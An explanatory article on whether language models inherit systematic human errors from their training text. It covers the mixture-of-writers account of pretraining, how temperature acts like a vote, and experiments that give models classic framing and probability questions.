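# Do language models inherit human errors from the text they learn from?

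## Why text written by people might pass on their errors

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next piece of text, and such models run assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn mostly from human writing, and people make mistakes, many of them in consistent ways. For example, most people misjudge certain probabilities in the same direction, and most change their choice when the same options are worded differently. A model that learns from people's text may therefore pick up their mistakes along with their knowledge.

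Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, give two reasons for wanting to know whether models inherit human errors. Banks and other firms are giving models work that people used to do, such as financial advice and risk assessment, and social scientists have begun to use models in place of human participants in experiments. A human bias is a defect in an adviser, but a model that stands in for a human participant needs to have the biases people have.

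### How a language model is made

Developers start with pretraining, in which they give the program an enormous body of text. For OpenAI's GPT-3, this was hundreds of billions of words from websites, books and articles. The program reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word the writer used. After a huge number of these adjustments, the program predicts text well.

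Pretraining doesn't check whether a sentence is true. If someone on a gambling forum wrote that tails is "due" after five heads in a row, pretraining trains the model to predict "due" in that sentence, even though a fair coin is still equally likely to land heads or tails.

After pretraining, a language model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training, which includes all later training, turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate replies, and the training rewards the model for replies that people are likely to prefer. Developers may also train the model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reward it for correct answers.

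Researchers disagree about how much each stage of training matters. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, conjectured that next-word prediction shapes a model's basic nature more than instruction tuning does, because it takes up far more of the training. But human ratings can also introduce human error, since raters have biases too. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, add that training on ratings optimises for engagement and persuasion rather than rationality.

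### What counts as an error

To judge whether an answer is wrong, economists use a rational benchmark with two parts, which Bini and colleagues adopt for their experiments. The benchmark for choices is expected utility theory, under which a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it would be for them) by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. The benchmark for beliefs is probability theory, particularly Bayes' law, which determines how much new evidence should change a probability.

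Expected utility theory leaves people free to like what they like. What it rules out is a certain kind of inconsistency, and a pair of questions from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shows which. In one question, a person receives 1,000 on top of whatever they own and then chooses between an even chance of winning another 1,000 and a sure gain of 500. In the other, the person receives 2,000 and then chooses between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Write W for what the person owned at the start, and the final outcomes are these:

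| Starting gift | Sure option | Gamble (even chance of each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, then a choice between gains | W + 1,500 | W + 1,000 or W + 2,000 |
| 2,000, then a choice between losses | W + 1,500 | W + 1,000 or W + 2,000 |

The two rows are the same, so under expected utility theory both choices depend on whether u(W + 1,500) is larger or smaller than ½u(W + 1,000) + ½u(W + 2,000), where u is utility. A cautious person should take the sure option both times, and a person who enjoys risk should gamble both times. Most people instead take the sure 500 when the question is worded in terms of gains and gamble when it is worded in terms of losses.

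Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explained this by noting that people usually think of small sums as gains or losses from where they stand, rather than as changes to their total wealth. Once they have the gift, they leave it out of the comparison. Suppose that the felt value of a gain grows like its square root, so that a second 500 adds less than the first. A sure 500 is then worth about 22.4 and an even chance of 1,000 about 15.8, so people choose the sure gain. If the pain of a loss grows in the same way, the sure loss hurts more than the gamble, so people choose the gamble. Loss aversion, the habit of giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, plays no part here because it would multiply the pain of both options in the second question by the same number. The reversal is a framing effect, meaning that the choice depends on how the question describes the options.

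This error is a bias, because most people depart from the benchmark in the same direction. Suppose a thousand people guess the length of a road that is 100 kilometres long. If their guesses scatter evenly around 100, the errors are noise and the average is about right. If most people guess about 80, the average is near 80 too, however many people are asked. A program that learns from millions of writers could therefore, in principle, average out their noise but still learn their bias.

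It also matters whether a question is about beliefs or preferences, because a belief question has a correct answer. Kahneman and Tversky described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong concern for social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. People tend to rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". That ranking cannot be right whatever Linda is like, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

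Choices that depend on preference are harder to call errors. No fact about the world settles whether someone should prefer a sure 500 to an even chance of 1,000. Similarly, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) acknowledge in *LLM economicus?* that there is no universally agreed rational rate for discounting money that arrives later. Loss aversion is a borderline case. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, count it as a bias because gaining and losing the same sum should matter equally, especially when the stakes are small, but they also note a dispute over whether people are loss averse on average.

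Researchers usually judge preferences by their consistency. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman observed that the definition of rationality was contested, but that nearly everyone expects rational choices to be consistent and coherent. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues measured consistency by having each subject divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. They then calculated how close the 25 choices came to fitting a single stable ranking of the possible bundles. Subjects can get full marks whether they prefer meat or tomatoes.

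By that test, the gift questions do expose an error unless the person is exactly indifferent, but the test doesn't show which of the two choices is mistaken. An assistant that turns down a fair bet for a client who hates losing money may be serving the client well, whereas misstating the odds would not help any client. The Robert Penn Warren Center at Vanderbilt University describes the work of the philosopher David Thorstad on bias in language models. He argues for examining alleged biases one at a time, because some turn out not to be errors while others, including framing effects, are real.

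A bias is also different from a limit on ability. Someone who cannot multiply large numbers in their head will get the product wrong, but there is no interesting reason for all their wrong answers to lean one way. People who misjudge Linda, by contrast, usually know that a part cannot be larger than the whole. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, relies on the point that a systematic lapse in one kind of task does not show that a person or a model lacks the underlying ability. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see bias in a model that cannot do the arithmetic. Ross and colleagues guarded against this by using a model in each of their economic games only after it had passed a competence test, such as working out what each player would be paid.

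### The inheritance argument

The case for expecting human errors in language models goes in four steps.

1. Text records people's choices and judgements: what they bought and why, where they think a share price is heading, which risks they refuse.
2. Some of these choices and judgements are systematically wrong.
3. A program that predicts text well has to capture its regularities, and a systematic error is a regularity.
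4. When somebody asks the model for a choice or a judgement, it draws on those regularities, so its answer may repeat the error.

Decades of experiments on people support the claim that human errors are systematic. Because of how pretraining works, a good predictor will capture these errors, at least those common enough in writing. The assumption that the errors appear in text is less secure than it looks, since people seldom write down how they would choose between two gambles, and Ross and colleagues say only that biases "may be embedded in text data". The weakest step is the last, from predicting human errors to repeating them as an assistant. Predicting what a gambler would write next is a different task from answering a question as an assistant, and post-training is designed to make them differ.

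In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) point to older research on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in large bodies of text. Those numbers reproduced people's implicit associations about social groups. A purely statistical summary of text can therefore carry bias without anyone intending it, though this may not extend to errors about risk and probability.

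Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) make the most ambitious version of the inheritance argument in *Humans in Humans Out*. They argue that training on better text might not fix the problem. They start with a puzzle about a hand of cards that contains at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. Told that the hand contains an ace, most people conclude that it also contains a queen. This doesn't follow, because the hand could contain an ace, a king and a jack but no queen.

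On their theory of human reasoning, people treat the opening statement as a question about which of the two situations holds, and the mention of an ace as the answer. The same routine also produces correct inferences. When told that if there is an ace there is a king, and that there is an ace, nearly everyone correctly concludes that there is a king. The difference between this inference and the mistaken one shows only when people raise further questions, because only the correct inference still holds when they do.

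If that is how people think, a model could learn the routine from correct reasoning alone and then apply it where it fails. Text made up almost entirely of sound arguments would still teach the fallacy, and a model that got better at everyday reasoning would also reproduce common human errors more reliably. This assumes that the theory is right about people and that the model learns the general routine instead of many separate patterns. If human errors come from special-purpose shortcuts, as rival accounts claim, removing errors from the text should help much more.

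### Two reasons to expect something else

Human writing also contains probability textbooks, worked solutions, economics, and thousands of papers on these biases. A model that has learned from them might make fewer errors than the average writer. Yechiam and Tarabeih trace to Chen and colleagues the expectation that models should be far more rational than people if their training text includes the laws of rationality. Chen and colleagues found that the model they tested chose more consistently than their human subjects, but they did not settle why.

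Hansen and Lee reach a similar hypothesis from the premise that AI is fundamentally algorithmic and grounded in logic. They test it against the inheritance hypothesis. Their reasoning is weak, because a program that perfectly predicted the text of a gambling forum would make no calculation errors and still write that tails is due after a run of heads.

Older research gives the optimists better support. Camerer (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* that psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical models often predict better than experts. But such models typically learn from what happened, whereas a language model learns in pretraining from what people wrote about it. Text that describes a bias may not warn a model against it, either. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that a model can treat a report that people overweight losses as another example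 to copy, even when the report calls the behaviour a bias. Their experiments put such reports in the prompt, so they show copying when the model answers, but not what effect the same reports have during training.

The other reason to doubt inheritance is that a language model is a different kind of thing from a person and may make different errors. McCoy and colleagues compare this to human back pain, which we get because we walk on two legs with a body plan that evolved for four. Likewise, a model trained to predict likely text should do worse whenever the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They found, for instance, that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, a pattern unlike any human bias. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in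 *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, take a similar position about reasoning problems from psychology. They report that models' wrong answers often differ from the usual human ones and change from one attempt to the next. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, argue that even where models' choices shift as people's do, the underlying mechanism is different.

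The three expectations imply different answers to the gift questions. If models inherit human errors, they should take the sure gain and then gamble on the loss. If they have absorbed the theory, they should make the same choice both times, whichever it is. If their errors are their own, they might gamble on the gain and accept the sure loss, the opposite of most people's inconsistency, or switch when the order of the options changes. Either question alone would be weak evidence, since a sure 500 is both the popular answer and a rational one.

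The expectations also differ on how errors should change as models improve. If inheritance is the main cause of errors, models that predict human text better should reproduce common human errors more faithfully. If textbooks have more influence than the text containing those errors, the errors should fade. On McCoy and colleagues' account, mistakes should be more common when the task or the correct answer is rare, whether or not people find the problem hard.

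A model may inherit human errors on some kinds of question and not on others. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings moves a model towards human preferences, while more data and computing power help it give statistically correct answers to questions of belief. The same model could then favour sure gains, as people tend to, and still rank the statements about Linda correctly.

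## What learning to imitate many writers keeps and what it removes

Pretraining combines text from millions of people, so a language model does not learn to imitate any one of them. With some simplifying assumptions, we can work out what the model imitates instead and which human errors it inherits.

### The mixture

For each word of the training text, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. The average penalty is the cross-entropy, and pretraining makes it as small as possible. Suppose a question comes up many times in the text, and 70% of writers answer yes while 30% answer no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of p has an average penalty of

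−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

If 70% of writers give one answer to a question and 30% give another, a model that assigns probability p to the first answer has an average loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This loss is smallest at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. At p = 0.9 it is about 0.76, and at p = 1 it is infinite, because the model gives no probability to the other answer, which some writers give. The model therefore does best by matching how often writers give each answer, whether or not the answer is true.

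Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used this property to describe what an ideal imitator learns. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the description to writers who cover different subjects. With unlimited text and a flexible enough model, the result is a mixture of the writers:

f(y|x) = Σᵢ g(i|x) fᵢ(y|x)

Here x is the text so far, such as a question, and y is a possible continuation, such as an answer. The probability that writer i would continue x with y is fᵢ(y|x). The weight g(i|x) is the probability that an occurrence of x in the training text came from writer i, so the weights for any given x add up to 1. The sign Σᵢ means that we multiply g(i|x) by fᵢ(y|x) for each writer and add up the results, which gives f(y|x), the model's probability of continuing x with y.

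For the coin that has just landed heads five times, we can treat gamblers and statisticians as two writers. If gamblers write 70% of the passages about such runs and say that tails is due in 90% of theirs, while statisticians never say so, the model gives "tails is due" a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63.

Errors therefore enter the mixture in proportion to how often people write them, which can differ from how many people believe them. A gambler who posts every day has more influence than a statistician who rarely posts, and people who write nothing have no influence.

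Zhang and colleagues first concluded from this that a model cannot beat the best writer if every writer is equally likely to write about every question and the model answers with the mixture's own probabilities. The model's score is then exactly the average of the writers' scores, which cannot be higher than the best writer's score.

### Lower temperature works like a vote

A model need not answer with the mixture's own probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random its choice is. If two answers have probabilities p and 1 − p in the mixture, the model gives the first one with probability

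p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 1 the formula gives p. At T = 0.5 it squares both probabilities, which turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9. As T falls towards 0, the probability of the more likely answer approaches 1. Temperatures above 1 bring the two probabilities closer to even.

Two hypothetical cases show why this matters for human error. In one, 60% of writers give the right answer, and in the other, 70% make the same mistake.

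| Temperature | 60% of writers are right: how often the model is right | 70% share an error: how often the model repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 97% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 0, the model always gives the majority's answer. It is therefore always right in the first case, although four in ten writers are wrong, and always wrong in the second, although three in ten are right. The arithmetic is the same in both cases because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. Lowering the temperature makes minority answers less likely, so it reduces noise but amplifies a shared bias.

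As Zhang and colleagues point out, picking the most likely answer amounts to holding a vote among the writers. (Their formula for temperature differs from the usual one above, but the two agree at zero.) Under Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) summarises, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. With more than two possible answers, the vote can still work when each voter is usually wrong, as long as each is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one.

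When errors are correlated, a majority vote can be wrong more often than the average voter. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), its error rate is at most twice the average voter's, because the vote fails only on questions where at least half of the voters fail. Still, an error that 51% of writers share could become one that the model makes every time. When a question has many possible answers, the error doesn't even need a majority. If 25% of writers are right, 30% make the same mistake and the rest are spread across many other answers, the mistake is the most common answer.

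The same problem arises when models vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Removing noise

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from: denoising, selection and generalisation. In denoising, the model in effect takes a vote among the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues introduced this idea with an experiment on chess.

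"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" describes small language models trained on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models were given only the moves and results, not the rules or the players' ratings. Three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. When the temperature was close to zero, so that the models nearly always chose the move they rated most likely, the first two reached ratings of about 1500 in games against the chess program Stockfish. This fits the idea that a low temperature works like a vote among the players, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same way. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

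The third model did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves varied less in the positions they could compare, and suggested that this left less noise to remove. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. If so, players rated 1500 share many of the mistakes that hold them back, and a vote among them would not remove those mistakes.

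Abreu and colleagues tested denoising on facts. They built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, with 54,500 facts about them, so that the model could not have learned the answers beforehand. Each simulated writer had the right belief about 20% of the facts and random false beliefs about the rest. After training on text from 100 such writers, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered over 80% of questions about these facts correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' own.

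Writers who are wrong four times out of five can teach a model to be right four times out of five because their wrong answers are scattered. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 writers agree on the right answer. If the other 80 were spread evenly over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer would get two votes. This is the best possible case for denoising, because the writers' errors are independent. Errors like the one about Linda are close to the opposite case, in which writers all make the same error.

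Krestnikov (2026) compared the two cases directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the wrong solutions contained random slips, and in others all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. A model that imitated its training data perfectly would give the correct solution half the probability in both cases.

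The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), assigned 59% to the correct solution when the alternative contained a random slip and about 49% when it followed the false rule. The model therefore favored correct solutions modestly more than imitation predicts, but only when the errors were unpredictable. When the models wrote out their own solutions, always taking the most likely next character, those trained on random slips got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained on the false rule. Neither group solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems, which lowered both scores.

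The models also preferred the false rule more often when it was more common. When it made up 60% of the solutions, they preferred it to the correct solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they did so in 90%. An ideal imitator would have preferred the more common solution every time, so these models amplified the error less reliably than the formula suggests. Consistency alone doesn't explain their preferences either, since the correct solution kept an advantage, at about 56%, over one false rule that made only the first multiplication wrong.

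### Selecting the right writers

A vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters share, and Abreu and colleagues note that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it. Selection can avoid this problem because the weights g(i|x) depend on the question. Lawyers write more about law than doctors do, so lawyers get more weight on a legal question and the model's answer resembles a lawyer's.

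If a lawyer and a doctor each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right in their own field and guess in the other, each scores 70% on a test that is half law and half medicine. Suppose a model learns to imitate the mixture of their writing. If each of them writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, even at temperature 1. If each writes half the text in each field, it scores 70%, no better than either of them, and if each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, it scores 58%.

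For two writers a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the mixture can beat both only if

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_x(f_a) is the score that writer a can expect on question x, and E means the average over the test questions. The first bracket measures how much better a is than b on the question, and the second measures how much more of the text on it comes from a. On average, then, the better writer has to be the one who writes more.

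The mixture differs from a only when it answers like b, so its lead over a on question x is g(b|x)(r_x(f_b) − r_x(f_a)). Its lead over b is g(a|x)(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)). The mixture beats both writers only if both leads are positive on average. Their sum must then be positive on average too, which is the condition. Meeting it isn't enough, because if a is better on every question and also writes more about every question, the condition holds but a alone still beats the mixture.

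To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional facts into 5,000 areas, gave each writer knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the facts, and varied how closely writers kept to the areas they knew. With enough writers who kept closely to their own areas, the model's accuracy came close to 100%. It fell as they wrote more about other areas. This is limited evidence about shared misconceptions because the simulation still drew each writer's false beliefs separately and at random, so voting may have removed many of them even without selection.

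Cunningham (2023) made a similar argument earlier in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* and identified where it fails. A model that answers questions about insects like an entomologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. The people who write most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may be the least accurate. Selecting for people who write about a subject helps only if they know about it.

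Training mostly on expert text doesn't help much if many experts make the mistake too. Suppose experts write 80% of the text on a question and laypeople write 20%, and 70% of laypeople make a certain error. If only 10% of experts make it, its share of the mixture is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 22%, and a model at temperature 0 avoids it. If 60% of experts make it, its share is 62%, and the model makes it every time, which is more often than either experts or laypeople do.

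For the biases in this field, much depends on how the question is worded. The Linda puzzle probably appears mostly in writing about psychology, by people who know the answer. A question about whether to keep a share that has lost half its value is more likely to appear on an investors' forum. On this theory, a model could give the textbook answer to the famous version of a problem and the popular wrong answer to an everyday version.

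### Combining what different writers know

A model generalises when it answers a question that none of the writers could. For example, one writer knows who wrote a film, and another knows which award that screenwriter won. Neither knows which award the film's screenwriter won, but a model that has learned both facts might work it out.

Connecting facts known to different writers turned out to be much harder than voting or selection. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 chains that each lay within a single writer's knowledge. On chains that crossed from one writer's knowledge to another's, the model got 34% right, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. Wording the separate facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the middle step, naming the screenwriter before the award, it got over 60% right. This step splits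 the task into two questions, each of which somebody in the training text could have answered.

Abreu and colleagues attribute generalisation to a tendency to learn simple solutions. A model can memorise each chain of facts separately, or store the single facts along with a general method for linking them. Once the text contains enough chains, the general method takes less storage. Similarly, a model might apply Bayes' law from a textbook to a gamble that nobody has written about. But generalisation can also spread errors. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue that a model could pick up a fallacy from sound reasoning.

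### Errors that a model has learned but does not show

The weights also explain how a model can contain a bias without showing it. The mixture includes people with that bias, but a particular prompt may give them almost no weight.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model infers from a question what kind of writer would answer it. They trained Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to some of the questions in a set that invites popular misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers to other, unrelated questions in the set rose from 39% to 74%. When they trained it on false answers instead, the rate fell to 10%. Since the training questions gave no information about the test questions, they concluded that the training had shifted the model from imitating one kind of writer to imitating another.

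Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer in that set of questions, so part of this result may come from the model having learned to favor that answer. On a different collection of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence from chess. It studied Maia-2, a program that predicts the move a human player with a given rating would make, and collected more than a million positions in which the program blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. The program's learned weights are the same at both settings, so at the high setting it still contains everything it needs to produce the blunder.

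How accurately the program represents the position also barely changes with rating. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the program's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns this activity into a move, the program found the best move 82.8% of the time at the lowest ratings, up from 14.4%.

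Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, whereas a language model has to infer what kind of writer it is continuing. An earlier study, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), found that a model trained only on game records can infer the players' skill. Its internal activity contained an estimate of that skill, and shifting the estimate upwards made the model win up to 2.6 times as often in games that started from random positions.

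Post-training may change the weight given to each writer for all prompts at once. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is. The assistant would then resemble some writers much more than others. If those are careful writers, many popular errors should disappear from its answers, though the model might still draw on them when asked to predict what other people would say. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also take a model beyond imitation, because it rewards a correct answer even if no writer ever gave it.

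### What experiments should find

If the theory is roughly right, shared biases should survive training, and models' error rates should be closer to 0% or 100% than people's. Suppose the writers resemble the participants in an experiment and each question has two possible answers. At temperature 0, a model should then always make an error that 70% of people make and never make one that 40% make. An experiment that reports only whether the model shows the bias would not show this difference in strength.

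A model's answers should also vary less from run to run than people's answers vary from person to person, at least at low temperatures. At temperature 1, a model that perfectly imitated its mix of writers would vary as much as they do. But Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, found that even at temperature 1, four models showed only 10% to 72% of human variability. Something must have narrowed these models' answers before temperature had any effect, and post-training is an obvious candidate. Raising the temperature may not restore the variety, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one response will keep giving that response (*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, 2026).

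The remaining answers should be the popular ones. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found this in a word-association task, where the models whose responses varied least generally gave the most typical human responses.

Preference questions are more awkward, since a vote has no correct answer to find. Pooling can even create an inconsistency that none of the writers had. Imagine three equal groups of writers who rank a safe, a balanced and a risky investment:

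| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Balanced | Risky |
| B | Balanced | Risky | Safe |
| C | Risky | Safe | Balanced |

Each group's preferences are consistent, but two-thirds of the writers prefer safe to balanced, two-thirds prefer balanced to risky, and two-thirds prefer risky to safe. These majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. A model at temperature 0 that answered the three questions in separate conversations would reproduce the cycle and fail a test of rationality that every writer would pass. The problem should shrink within one conversation, because the model's earlier answers become part of x and give more weight to the writers who agree with them.

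The theory is a weak guide to experiments because nobody knows the weights for real training text. If a model shows a human bias, we can say that people with the bias wrote most of the relevant passages, and if it doesn't, we can say that experts did. The theory is more reliable for errors that hardly any writer makes, since imitation alone is unlikely to produce them. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 has trouble decoding improbable messages, which seems to be an error of this kind.

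## Answers to classic questions about risk and probability

The simplest way to look for inherited errors is to give models the questions that psychologists gave to people. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz did this with GPT-3 in 2023. In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tried puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 together and the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 0.10, but it costs 0.05. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hagendorff's team found such errors in earlier models but far fewer in ChatGPT.

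### Sixteen questions and twelve models

Bini and colleagues gave twelve models six preference questions and ten belief questions from this literature. They tested a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). The four large models came out in 2023 and 2024, so they are several generations behind the models in use at the end of 2026.

Each model answered each question 100 times at temperature 0.5. When a question had two parts, like the pair about gifts of 1,000 and 2,000, the model answered both in one reply, with an instruction to treat them as separate. Bini and colleagues coded an answer as rational if it met the rational benchmark, as human-like if it departed from the benchmark in the way most people do, and otherwise as "other". For the preference questions, the large models gave this many human-like answers out of 100:

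| Usual human answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure gain, but gamble when the same outcomes look like losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Turn down an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, but a sure loss of $5 to a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing $5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive five minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but not on a $125 one | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
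| Take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore gave human-like answers most of the time on five of the six questions, Claude 3 Opus on four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three each.

On the ten belief questions, by contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. All four models ranked the statements about Linda correctly every time and always gave tails a probability of one half after a coin landed heads.

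Three of the belief questions test the same principle, that small samples vary more than large ones. One is whether a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45 will record more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the smaller hospital. Another is whether 9 draws from an urn of 10 beads or 15 draws from an urn of 100, both with replacement, give a better chance of guessing the majority colour. The answer is the 15 draws, because the size of the urn doesn't matter. GPT-4 was right about the hospitals every time and wrong about the urns every time. Llama 3 70B was right about the urns every time and about the hospitals 88 times, but always failed the third question, about the heights of young men. Neither model seems to have applied the principle wherever it was relevant.

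In 52 of the 64 pairings of a large model with a question, all the model's answers fell into the same category. This fits the all-or-nothing pattern the theory predicts, although post-training may have contributed to it along with the low temperature.

### Which of the human-like answers are errors

For the gift questions, Bini and colleagues counted only choosing the sure option in both parts as rational. They coded gambling both times as "other", even though it is just as consistent. This doesn't affect the large models' results on these questions, because none of their answers were coded that way. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all reversed their choice just as people do, even though they answered both parts in a single reply and could have used the first answer to keep the second consistent.

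How the answers are coded matters more for the question about small chances of $5,000. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave only "other" answers, as did Llama 3 70B in 72 of 100 cases. But any combination of choices fits some utility function, because the question's two parts involve different levels of wealth. A person who buys both lottery tickets and insurance is irrational only if we also assume that their utility function curves the same way at every level of wealth.

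Turning down an even chance to win $110 or lose $100 isn't necessarily an error either. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook assumption, a person should accept whenever they own more than $1,100. A poorer or more cautious person can refuse without being inconsistent.

The urn question has a similar problem, because choosing the known urn both times need not be a mistake. Choosing it when red wins suggests a belief that the other urn has fewer than 50 red balls, and choosing it again when black wins suggests a belief that the other urn has fewer than 50 black balls. These beliefs can't both be true of an urn with 100 balls. But someone who thinks the colours are equally likely has no reason to prefer either urn, so they can pick the known one twice without hurting their chances. The prompt didn't let the models say they were indifferent. This was the only question on which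 all four models always gave the human-like answer.

Claude 3 Opus always gave answers coded as "other" on the calculator problem. If either consistent answer counted as rational, the model must have chosen to drive across town for the expensive calculator but not for the cheap one. More likely, only one of the two consistent answers again counted as rational, and the model gave the other.

The human-like answer is clearly inconsistent only on the questions about the gifts, the calculators and the delayed payments. Each of the four models usually gave that answer on at least two of these three. So the finding that models share some human inconsistencies still holds despite the problems with the coding, though the counts of three, four and five are less reliable.

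### Larger and newer models

Bini and colleagues found that the large models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older ones to give a human-like answer to a preference question, but 41 points more likely to give a rational answer to a belief question. Claude 2 usually gave the human-like answer to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was usually right on two, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

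Comparing large models with small ones of a similar generation gives weaker results. Large models were 24 points more likely to be rational about beliefs. On preferences, they were 33 points less likely to be rational and 22 points more likely to give human-like answers, but the 22-point difference could be due to chance. The comparison also treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, even though GPT-4o is newer and scores slightly higher on a general knowledge test. The sizes of most commercial models are unofficial estimates.

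In *Artificially Biased Intelligence* (January 2026), Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans tested many more models, 48 in all, for eleven biases that affect investors. According to LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?*, the study used 25 pairs of prompts for each bias. One prompt in each pair is neutral and the other contains something that might trigger the bias, so researchers can measure the trigger's effect by comparing the answers, without deciding which investment is best.

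One prompt in *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) described a bond as having a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating, and another described the same bond as having a 10% chance of losing it. The models were much more likely to recommend the bond when the description was positive. In a test of anchoring, the models received everything they needed to value a share, plus the irrelevant fact that it had traded at $50 a year earlier. That price influenced their valuations.

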